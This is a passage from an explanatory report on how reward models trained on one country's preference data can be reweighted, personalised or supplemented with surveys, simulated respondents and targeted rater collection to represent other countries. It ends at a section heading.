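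On another 6,796 comparisons that the method had not used, the loss fell from 0.6631 to 0.5572, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The typical probability given to the chosen answer rose from about 52% to 57%. The researchers used 100 separate examples to decide when to stop training, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights work best before a network has fitted all its training data. Weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion, each trained for a single pass over the data.

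Driss and colleagues also tested how to divide scarce target data. At every budget they tried, they got the best results by reserving 250 target comparisons to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data. A developer with 1,000 foreign comparisons might do the same, and the learned weights might favour home users whose choices resemble those of people abroad. Nobody appears to have tested this across countries. Mathematics is also an easier target than foreign opinion, since many Arena users presumably agree with experts about whether a proof is correct, while weighting cannot recover a foreign opinion that no home user expressed.

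### What a single score does with disagreement

Even with perfect weights, each answer gets a single score for all users. In the invented dataset, the weighted scores rank B above A for everyone, including the 70% of home users who prefer A, so weighting changes which group's preference the model fails to match.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how a reward model combines conflicting preferences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. If raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and the model is flexible enough, it ranks answers by how often each one wins. This is the same as a voting rule called the Borda count, whose winner is not always the answer that most people like best.

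Suppose the weights match the population perfectly, and 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers in 55% of comparisons. B beats C every time and A in 45% of comparisons, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, but it would have ranked A first if C had not been among the answers. So the ranking depends on which answers a developer chooses to show, as well as on whose choices it weights.

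Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the rest. Weights could give poorer students their correct share of the data, but if they are a minority of all students, the chatbot would still learn to mention the grant less.

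"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" suggests that a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. On data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, such a model could detect where the two conflicted without being told which ratings were which. A developer could use it to find prompts on which its raters disagree, but it would not reveal disagreement with people missing from the data.

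Another option is to choose weights for fairness instead of population share. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes a method that raises the weights of the groups the model currently serves worst. On survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method improved the result for the worst-served country compared with standard training. But *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that no single reward can represent sufficiently diverse preferences, so better weights can only improve the compromise between groups.

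### Giving each country its own score

A reward model can avoid the compromise if its input identifies whose preferences it is predicting. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 80% of people in the first prefer a blunt answer to a deferential one, while 80% in the second prefer the deferential answer. Correctly weighted data are split evenly, so a model that gives each answer a single score for everyone rates them equally, and either answer pleases half of the people. A model that takes the country as an input can score the blunt answer 1.39 higher than the deferential one in the first country and 1.39 lower in the second. Showing people the answer with the higher score for their country would please 80% of them.

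Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review several models that use information about the rater. A simple version for countries would be

score of an answer in a country = shared score + country adjustment

All 100,000 comparisons help estimate the shared score, so the model can still learn from the home data that broken code is bad. Only the adjustment for each country has to be estimated from its own users' comparisons. If the developer penalises large adjustments, a country with few comparisons stays close to the shared score, much as MRP pulls estimates for small strata towards its predictions. A country with no comparisons gets no adjustment, so its people get whatever the shared score favours.

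The developer could also keep separate models. Oh and colleagues did this for seven countries, with the mixed results described earlier. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data, which teaches it mainly the majority's preferences, and then continues training a copy on a minority's data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a scoring model for each rater by mixing a few shared components in different proportions, which needs less data per person than training a full model for each. The raters' models can then serve as members of a simulated jury.

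Country-specific scores help only if the main model can use them. If it has no information about where a user lives when it writes an answer, training on several countries' scores will again produce a single compromise between them. The scores must also be comparable across countries. If Jordanian scores ran from 1 to 2 and American scores from 5 to 9, a training method that pooled them would treat every answer written for Jordanians as a failure. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by judging each answer relative to the scores of its own preference group.

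A developer that can't or won't ask where users live could vary the answers instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training a model so that its answers reflect groups in proportion to their size. In the simplest case, if 41% of people prefer A and 59% prefer B, the model would give A 41% of the time. Users would then get the answer they prefer about 52% of the time, compared with 59% if everyone got B, but people who prefer A would sometimes get it.

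Separate scores for each country make sense only when people want different things. If raters disagree about a drug dose, some of them are wrong, and separate scores would preserve their mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical test for this in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Their model divides disagreement by source into item difficulty, raters' lasting tendencies, temporary lapses from causes such as tiredness, and the fit between a particular rater and item. It then assesses whether the labels look more like noisy readings of one truth or like several valid views. They tried it on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, so its performance on moral questions is unknown.

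Separate scores for each country need more data than one weighted average, even where they are the right choice. If the 1,000 foreign comparisons came equally from 50 countries, each country would have 20. On a question that splits people evenly, 20 answers have a margin of error of about ±22 points, so the developer could not reliably tell a country where 60% prefer A from one where 60% prefer B.

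## Can existing surveys or simulated respondents stand in for the missing users?

Survey researchers have asked Zimbabweans about family, work, religion and obedience, even if no Zimbabwean has ever rated a developer's chatbot. The developer could turn such survey answers into preference data to stand in for the missing users' ratings. It could also train or prompt a language model to answer as people in a country missing from its data would. Researchers call the result a simulated respondent, and a group of them a "silicon sample".

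### From survey answers to preference data

Agarwal and colleagues built their PLURAL dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept questions about how people ought to live, such as which qualities children should learn. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

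For each respondent, a language model received the person's demographic details and their answers to one of 41 groups of questions. It then wrote five triplets, each with a request for advice that such a person might make, an answer they should prefer, and an answer they should reject. A model then expanded both answers into typical chatbot replies. In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it.

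The two answers in each triplet deliberately take different positions, unlike most pairs in the preference datasets that barely changed models' opinions in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 random triplets and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's survey answers. The models still made occasional cultural mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

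The method yields about 20,000 triplets per country, but they reflect the views of only 100 people. On a question that splits a country evenly, 100 respondents give a margin of error of about ±10 points. A developer could reduce that margin by running the process on all the survey's respondents, but this would cost more.

The researchers used DPO to train five copies of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, one each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a separate study that used answers from about 17,300 middle managers to score 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal or merit-based bonuses. Another model placed each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured how far each copy's average on each dimension was from its country's GLOBE score.

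Training reduced this error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user lived reduced it by 6.3% at most. For India, 5,000 triplets based on real respondents cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for 5,000 triplets based on invented personas. With two Qwen models, which the researchers tested only for Brazil, the reduction was 6% to 7%.

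The copies matched their countries more closely on seven of the nine dimensions. They matched less closely on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity, and hardly changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier safety training may have discouraged less egalitarian answers.

They also asked 176 people which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. The table shows how often people chose the PLURAL copy's answer over the original model's, and over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of human comparisons from five countries.

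| Country | Chosen over the original model | Chosen over the Community Alignment model |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72% | 62% |
| Japan | 71% | No Japanese data |
| Brazil | 58% (not significant) | 52% (not significant) |
| Malaysia and Zimbabwe | Too few people to test | Too few people to test |

These percentages probably overstate how noticeable the change would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. The evaluators were also mostly young men in India and Brazil. The recruitment platform had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the test also lacked the people whose judgement would have been most useful.

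The five copies remained much more alike than the five countries. The average gap between two copies was 0.089 points, or 18% of the average gap between two countries' GLOBE profiles (0.494). Training on the preferred answers but not the rejected ones raised that share to as much as 30%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data contain national differences that current training methods only partly preserve. But much of each copy's gain might come from a shift that all five made. Scoring the Indian copy against Japan's profile would help separate the two explanations.

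The remaining error is large too. The Indian copy ended 0.94 points from India's profile, which is more than the average gap between two of these countries. Some of that distance may come from comparing an AI judge's scores with managers' questionnaire answers.

### Predicting answers in countries nobody surveyed

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from surveyed countries how people elsewhere would answer. Their prompts named a country and gave a World Values Survey question with lettered options. They trained the model so that the probability it gave each letter matched the share of people in that country who chose that option.

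The researchers trained on 46 countries and 150 questions, and held out several countries and questions for testing. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 model on eight African countries that were not in the training data. A score of 1 means the predicted and real distributions are identical.

| Questions | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
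|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Training helped a great deal, but when the prompt named the wrong country, about three-quarters of the gain remained on familiar questions and more than four-fifths on new ones. The model had mainly learned how people in general answer such surveys, and naming the right country added a little.

A developer with feedback from one country would face a harder task than the one in the bottom row. Nobody has asked people in other countries which of two chatbot answers they prefer, so the model would have to predict answers to a new kind of question in a new country. The models' predictions also varied less between countries than people's real answers did. Cao and colleagues advise against relying on such simulations for now.

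### Are simulations worst where they are needed most?

Language models learn about people largely from text, and poorer countries with fewer internet users produce less of it. Simulated respondents may therefore be least accurate for the countries where real data are scarcest. The developer would then replace the missing users' answers with the model's assumptions, which may resemble the views of existing users.

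Jian and colleagues had nine open models predict how demographic groups in 59 countries would answer 160 World Values Survey questions. The models' average similarity to the real answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Most models were more accurate in countries with higher incomes, more internet use and better governance. Accuracy was high in North America, Australia and Europe and low in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The most accurate model scored about 0.80 in its best country and 0.66 in its worst.

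That model's errors on Iraq were systematic. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, and the model predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis were closer to real Americans than to real Iraqis. Adding these simulated respondents to a dataset could count American opinion twice while appearing to fix the coverage gap.

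Even in well-documented countries, simulated respondents may reflect little more than general assumptions about the country. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 survey questions using the profiles of people in 30 European countries. When the profiles contained only gender and age, the simulated national averages had no relation to the real ones. Naming the country raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement. The models could barely predict how answers differed between people in the same country.

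Simply averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, with no language model, gave more accurate national figures than any of the simulations. Wang also points out that a country's name may prompt a model to reproduce either people's real attitudes or what others say about them, and that comparing averages cannot distinguish the two. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulated people can flatten or caricature identity groups.

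Real data from a country can make simulated respondents more accurate. When Jian and colleagues added a group's actual answers to three related questions to the prompt, the most accurate model's score in its worst country rose from about 0.66 to 0.71, while its best score hardly changed. But such answers are available only where somebody has run a survey. Prompting in the local language also helped some models, though the gains were uneven. Asked in English whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first, one model predicted with certainty that they would choose freedom. In Arabic it gave security a 79% probability, and the real share was 90%.

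Jian and colleagues trained five models with two preference-training algorithms, using either Anthropic's comparisons from American crowdworkers or a version labelled by a GPT model. In eight of the ten combinations of model and algorithm, human labels produced a more accurate model than GPT labels did, mostly by a small margin. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than before training, and neither source of labels reliably made accuracy more equal between countries.

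All the models in these simulation tests date from early 2025 or before, and none has more than 72 billion parameters. Today's strongest models may contain more information about Iraq. But size alone did not help in this study, since the most accurate of the nine models had only 9 billion parameters.

### Correcting a simulation with a few real answers

A developer does not have to trust a simulation if it can measure the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a small number of real answers. For an average, the formula is

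corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

The first average covers a large group of simulated people, and the second covers a small sample of real people whom the model also simulated. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

In an invented example, a developer simulates 10,000 adults in a missing country, using profiles from its census, and 62% of them prefer answer A. It then asks 200 randomly chosen adults there, and 44% prefer A. The simulation of those same 200 people had predicted 59%, so it was 15 points too high. The corrected estimate is

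62% + (44% − 59%) = 47%

The corrected estimate differs slightly from the 44% in the human sample because that sample happens to contain fewer of the kind of people the simulation predicts will choose A. The correction reverses the apparent majority, but the human sample is so small that the true figure could still be above 50%.

How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. The 95% margin of error is

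1.96 × √(variance of the individual errors / 200 + variance of the simulated answers / 10,000)

| Data used | Simulation matches the person's real answer | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people and the simulation | 85% of the time | ±5.0 points |
| 200 people and the simulation | 75% of the time | ±6.7 points |
| 200 people and the simulation | 65% of the time | ±8.0 points |
| 200 people alone | – | ±6.9 points |

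A poor simulation makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every simulated answer by a number between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. At 0, the estimate uses only the human answers.

Wang's results are discouraging because a simulation that gets a national average roughly right but misses the differences between individuals does not narrow the margin of error. The human sample already measures the average.

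Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found similarly modest gains on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%. With 100 human answers and a tuned correction, the error was between 3% and 5%. But on average, the simulation improved precision only as much as interviewing 1% to 7% more people would have. The tuning had given simulated answers weights of roughly 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates depended mostly on the human answers.

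Human answers can also help train the simulator. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that cut the amount of real data needed by 53% to 69%. With a budget of 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and keeping 800 for the correction.

A correction that is right overall can be wrong for a particular group. In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A developer that pools several missing countries and applies one correction could worsen the estimate for one of them.

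Krsteski and colleagues also note that the method corrects the estimate but leaves the simulated answers as biased as before. A reward model trained on those answers would learn the bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula when an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features. Their main guarantee does not cover large neural networks, so applying it to a modern reward model would take further work.

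Above all, the human sample has to come from the target population. A survey of 200 Americans cannot show how wrong a simulation of Kenyans is. If a developer has no answers from Kenya, it can instead measure the simulation's error in countries that have surveys. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) formalizes this approach. Suppose the developer simulates 19 surveyed countries and the largest error is 14 points. If Kenya is like a random draw from the same set of countries, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest error of the 20. An interval of ±14 points around Kenya's simulated figure would therefore contain the true figure 95% of the time, ignoring sampling error.

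Tan and Zrnic tried the method on Americans' feelings towards social and political groups, using errors from an earlier survey to set the width of the intervals. These intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended, while intervals that treated simulated people as real were far too narrow and missed them. The assumption that past errors are a guide to new ones is harder to defend across countries. If survey organisations tend to reach richer and better-connected countries, Jian and colleagues' results suggest that the error in an unsurveyed country will be larger than past errors imply.

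### What surveys leave out

Unlike chatbot ratings, surveys can reach people who never use a chatbot. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) notes that interviewers for the World Values Survey mostly visit people at home and have covered more than 120 societies since 1981. But the combined survey behind PLURAL includes only 92 countries and territories, and Cao and colleagues had data from only eight of Africa's more than 50 countries. Filling in a missing country by averaging its neighbours works well in Europe, where survey teams visit nearly every country, but it helps little where the neighbours are missing too.

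The survey answers are also getting old. Fieldwork for the combined survey ran from 2017 to 2022, and the GLOBE scores that Agarwal and colleagues used as their standard come from a book published in 2004. A model trained on recent answers could move closer to a country's present values and further from its GLOBE profile. Developers would need to update the data regularly on topics where opinion changes quickly, such as homosexuality.

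Translation adds another source of error. A question may have a slightly different meaning in each language, so a gap between two countries may partly reflect the wording. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that this problem arises twice with simulated respondents, because a model trained mostly on English then has to answer a questionnaire in, say, Lithuanian. PLURAL's triplets are all in English, which makes countries easier to compare but removes whatever the original wording conveyed.

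The largest gap is between the attitudes people hold and the chatbot answers they prefer. Someone who tells an interviewer that obedience is important in children may still want balanced advice about a rebellious teenager. PLURAL cannot record that preference because the researchers told the models writing the triplets to take sides, so neither answer is neutral. Surveys also contain almost nothing about how long, warm or blunt an answer should be, which is what ordinary ratings record best. A developer could therefore use surveys for positions and ratings for style, though the ratings would still reflect only the home country's taste.

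Developers may not want to teach a model some survey answers. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains arguments for that view. Agarwal and colleagues let developers decide what to do with these arguments.

Their results also don't show that people would rather use the adapted models. They asked evaluators separately which answer was typical of their country and which matched their own values, but reported only the judgments of what was typical, because the sample was too small to estimate what people in a country personally prefer. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan values harmony and unity, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

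## How well does targeted collection work, and how much is needed?

Targeted collection means gathering new feedback from groups or countries missing from the existing data. For example, a developer with no feedback from Kenya could pay Kenyans to compare a model's answers. Their choices would be direct evidence of what they prefer, so the developer would no longer have to assume that Kenyans have the same preferences as Americans with the same traits. But it would have to decide how many people to ask, in which countries and languages, and what to do with the millions of ratings it already has.

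### Adding mobile phones to landline polls

American pollsters faced similar decisions as people gave up their landlines. They began drawing numbers at random from two lists, one of landlines and one of mobiles. Most Americans then had both kinds of phone, so they had two chances of being selected.

Some pollsters interviewed whoever answered on either the landline or the mobile list and gave people with both phones half the weight of everyone else. Those weights are right only if people with both are equally likely to answer each phone. *Cell-Phone Sampling* (Lambert, Langer and McMenemy 2010) describes how ABC News and The Washington Post avoided that assumption by using the mobile list only to find people without a landline. Interviewers asked everyone who answered a mobile whether they also had a landline, and ended the call with the roughly 60% who did. The pollsters then weighted the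 two groups to match government estimates of how many adults had only a mobile, and raked the combined sample by age, race, sex and education.

Screening out willing respondents who also had a landline cost less overall than interviewing everyone who answered a mobile. Each mobile-only interview cost about three times as much as a landline interview, while a mobile interview with anyone who answered cost twice as much. But interviewing everyone required many more mobile interviews to reach the same number of mobile-only people. Lambert and colleagues estimated that screening added 26% to the cost of a landline poll and interviewing everyone added 33%.

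Adding interviews with mobile-only people changed the results only a little at first. Answers to attitude questions moved by an average of 0.45 points in August 2008 and 0.83 points in three polls between November 2009 and February 2010. The interviews also improved precision. Among mobile-only respondents, 45% were under 30, compared with 8% of landline respondents, so the few young people on landlines no longer needed such large weights. In the November poll, this raised the effective sample size from about 630 to 730 for every 1,000 interviews.

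However, screening can exclude people who affect the result. In Pew's 2010 election polls, it would have left out people with both a landline and a mobile who answered their mobiles, and these people moved the result further from the landline figure.

A developer's existing feedback is like the landline list. The developer could recruit new raters only in the countries missing from that feedback, which is cheaper, or also recruit some at home. The home recruits would show how much people who press a feedback button differ from other people in the same country.

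### What are the old ratings still worth?

Once the developer has a small, sound sample of the target population, it could ignore the old ratings or combine the two. Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, studied when a large biased source is worth adding to a small random one. A simple combination is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × new estimate

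A larger w makes the result less noisy but more biased. Suppose the old data are so plentiful that they have no sampling error, only a bias of b. If v is the squared standard error of the new estimate, the weight that makes the typical squared error smallest is

w = v / (v + b²)

For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 500 new respondents give a v of 0.25/500, or 0.0005. The table applies the formula to four sizes of bias.

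| Bias of the old data | Best weight on the old data | Typical error of the combined estimate | The old data are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 0.5% | 2.2 points | 3 new respondents |
| 10 points | 5% | 2.2 points | 25 new respondents |
| 5 points | 17% | 2.0 points | 100 new respondents |
| 2 points | 56% | 1.5 points | 625 new respondents |

The new respondents alone would have a typical error of 2.2 points. The first row uses the bias from the earlier invented example, a census of 200 million people in one country. Adding that census to the new sample improves the estimate as much as interviewing three more people would.

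Elliott and Haviland conclude that a biased source is of little use if its bias exceeds a tenth of a standard deviation. This limit is 5 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, and 3 points on one where 10% say yes. American opinion on divorce differs by 17 points from that of all adults in Pew's 25 countries, which is far beyond the limit. The bias in home users' ratings of code is probably well within it.

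In practice the developer doesn't know the bias. It can compare the old estimate with the new one, but the difference includes the new sample's error. If the true bias is 2 points and the new sample has 500 people, the observed difference will usually be between −2 and 6 points. The old data would get all the weight if the difference were 0, but only 12% if it were 6. Elliott and Haviland therefore recommend a random sample of at least 1,000 to 10,000 people, along with thousands of cheap responses from the biased source.

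A small random sample can also supply the population figures needed to weight a volunteer sample, as *Blending of Probability and Non-Probability Samples* (2019) discusses for a survey of military caregivers. Volunteers may differ from everyone else in subtle ways that no census records, and a random sample can show how common those traits are in the population. For instance, a developer could use one to estimate how many people in the home country mainly want emotional support from a chatbot, then weight the ratings collected there to match. This would improve the estimate only for the home country.

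### Who has rated answers so far?

Researchers have published several datasets of feedback from more than one country. The usual starting point is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected through the recruitment site Prolific at the end of 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants scored replies from up to four models, then continued talking to the one they liked best. Meta followed in 2025 with Community Alignment, for which it hired people through a data-labelling platform to pick the best of four answers (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

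For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to score answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a general-purpose dataset built at NVIDIA, with separate sets of comparisons for general questions, science, code and languages other than English.

| Dataset | People who gave feedback | Where they lived or came from | Amount of feedback | Language |
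|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Residents of 38 countries, born in 75 | 8,011 conversations | Almost all English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | 66% not in English |
| CARE | 9, plus 9 more who checked a sample | Native speakers of three languages | About 31,700 rated answers | Chinese, Arabic and Japanese |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | 77 countries and regions | 40,476 comparisons | English and 13 others |

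A dataset can recruit raters from many countries and still draw most of them from a few. In HelpSteer3's set of general questions, 57% of the raters were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. Most raters from elsewhere worked on code or on other languages. PRISM set a quota for each country to prevent active European workers from filling every place. It could match the population's age, gender and ethnicity only in Britain and the United States, because Prolific offered such samples nowhere else. PRISM as a whole still has too many White, Western and educated people.

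The rules for cleaning the data also affect how well targeted collection works. Each HelpSteer3 comparison had three to five raters. The researchers kept the three who agreed most and discarded the comparison if those three still disagreed strongly, since the task might be too subjective. That makes sense for checking code. But if raters in Lagos and Toronto disagreed about an answer on divorce, the same rule could delete the difference the developer had paid to find.

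### Did the new feedback make a difference?

PRISM gives direct evidence that the choice of raters affects which model looks best. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by all participants' scores and then by region. One small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa than overall, and a Google model ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this is noise, because rankings from as few as 100 people varied a good deal.

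In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. Groups of men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of White participants chose models that scored slightly better across the whole sample but left non-White participants worse off. A developer that looked only at the average would have preferred the White groups' choices. No model could please everyone, since even the most popular one was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

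In the CARE experiments, Guo and colleagues also trained models on the new feedback. They used DPO on four small open models and had GPT-4o grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 against answers that people had approved.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 6.5 to 6.9 | 5.3 to 5.8 | 5.1 to 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 7.3 to 7.6 | 4.6 to 5.1 | 3.8 to 4.0 |
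| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3.8 to 4.9 | 3.3 to 3.9 | 2.6 to 3.1 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 3.5 to 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 2.3 to 2.3 |

Training on CARE usually worked better than training on general preference datasets that had 3 to 17 times as many comparisons. Mistral, the weakest model, gained little. Guo and colleagues think a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preferences can help. Models first trained on more Japanese text did much better on the Japanese questions than models trained on preferences alone.

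A few well-informed raters are enough when most people in a culture would give the same answer. Two people supplied most of the judgements for the whole Arab world, but many of the questions concern proverbs, food or everyday manners, and when other native speakers scored a sample of the answers, their scores correlated with the originals at about 0.9. Estimating what share of Egyptians would prefer a particular answer about divorce would require more raters.

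Wang and colleagues found that non-English feedback changed how a reward model scores style. They trained one reward model on HelpSteer3's English comparisons and another on its comparisons in other languages, then tested both on pairs of correct and wrong answers. When both answers were short, each model scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, this fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the non-English model. The raters' countries may have contributed to the difference, but the two groups of raters also worked for different companies and judged responses to different prompts.

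### People cannot choose an answer that no model offers

New raters add little if the answers they see all express much the same values. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, preference datasets with this problem barely changed models' opinions. Some grieving users, for example, would like a chatbot's reply to draw on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can only pick the best-written one.

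To measure how common this problem is, Meta's researchers used a World Values Survey framework that places values on two scales, one from traditional values, such as religion, to secular ones, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The polling company YouGov showed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries everyday requests, each with replies that the researchers had edited to express different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

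Developers usually get several candidate answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed survival. More randomness did not reliably help, because it changes the wording of the answers more than the values they express.

The researchers' solution, which they call negatively correlated sampling, was to ask one model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to repeat their position. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four answers to each opening prompt, and the fourth is the model's ordinary reply.

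To test how the candidate answers affect training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge always choose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. They then trained models on those choices. When the candidates were PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than before. When the candidates were varied answers from a single model, the same judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the model before fine-tuning in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

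Real raters would not choose so consistently, so one country's feedback would probably have a weaker effect. Still, the result means a developer collecting ratings in Kenya should check the answers to be rated before recruiting raters. Answers that a model generates to reflect "diverse values" may also omit what Kenyans want. It would help to ask some participants to write or correct an answer, and CARE includes answers written by people.

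### Small samples from seven countries

Even a good dataset may contain only a few dozen people from each country. Oh and colleagues, who fine-tuned reward models on seven countries' PRISM ratings, used an existing general reward model to get more out of such small samples. They first discarded comparisons in which the general model already agreed confidently with the participant, since these would teach it little about the country. They then reduced the weight of comparisons in which it strongly disagreed. If the general model gives the answer that the participant rejected a lead of d points, the comparison's weight is

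weight = e^(−d)

A lead of 1.4 points cuts the weight to about a quarter.

With the smaller reward model, the best of three versions of this weighted training, chosen separately for each country, beat ordinary fine-tuning in six of the seven countries. Weighting without the filter beat ordinary fine-tuning only in South Africa and Australia, and its average accuracy was lower (61.1% against 62.1%). Most of the improvement seems to have come from the filter. Training on the 58% of comparisons it selected gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random 58%. The tuned settings also scored best, or close to it, on the test choices, which may make the results look better than they are.

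A developer trying to correct coverage error should be wary of the weights. Oh and colleagues intended them to reduce the influence of mistakes and extreme views, and some of the comparisons with the lowest weights involve garbled or offensive text. But if the general model learned mostly from American raters, strong disagreement with it may be what the developer hoped to learn from Chileans. On the test choices where the general model disagreed with the participant, ordinary fine-tuning predicted the participant's choice 27% of the time, and weighting alone 18%.

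The samples are also small. A country needed only a little over 20 participants to qualify, and the researchers tested on about 15% of participants, so some results may depend on just a few people.

### Who do online panels leave out?

Most of these projects recruit online and pay by the hour. People who lack internet access or have never heard of the recruitment site cannot take part. A developer could therefore close the gap in coverage between countries and still miss these people within each one.

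Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a score for how closely a sample's mix of people matches the world's. If p is a group's share of the sample and q its share of the population, then

index = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

A score of 1 means a perfect match. If all the raters live in a country with 4% of the population, the score by country is 0.04.

Global Dialogues is an online survey about AI with around 1,000 participants per wave from 50 to 70 countries. Seven waves scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on the index's finest measure, which divides the world into 2,699 groups by country, gender and age. At those scores, about two-thirds of each sample would have to belong to other groups for the sample to match the world's population. A sample of 1,000 cannot fill 2,699 groups, so even a perfectly planned one could reach only 0.79, and Global Dialogues achieved about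 43% of that. On a website for the index, the Collective Intelligence Project reports a score of 0.30 for a later wave of 904 people.

On broader measures, Global Dialogues scored 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.63 for whether people live in urban or rural areas. With only two categories, this means the rural share was off by 37 percentage points, presumably because people who join online panels live mostly in towns. Weighting could correct the mix, but matching the urban and rural shares within each country would make a few participants count so heavily that a wave of about 1,000 people would have an effective sample size of about 100.

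The index measures only the mix of groups, so a high score doesn't show that a 50-year-old woman on an online panel in rural India thinks like her offline neighbours. The World Values Survey has about 58,000 participants per wave but averages only 0.20 on the finest measure, because it covers fewer of the world's people and doesn't interview them in proportion to population. Its interviewers mostly visit people at home, so it may represent the countries it covers more accurately than a survey with a higher score.

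Language requirements also exclude people. PRISM accepted only English speakers. HelpSteer3 covers 13 languages besides English, including Dutch and Polish but not Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Speakers of the omitted languages could take part if they also spoke a covered one, but in many countries people who speak both have had more schooling than average.

### How to divide a budget between countries and people

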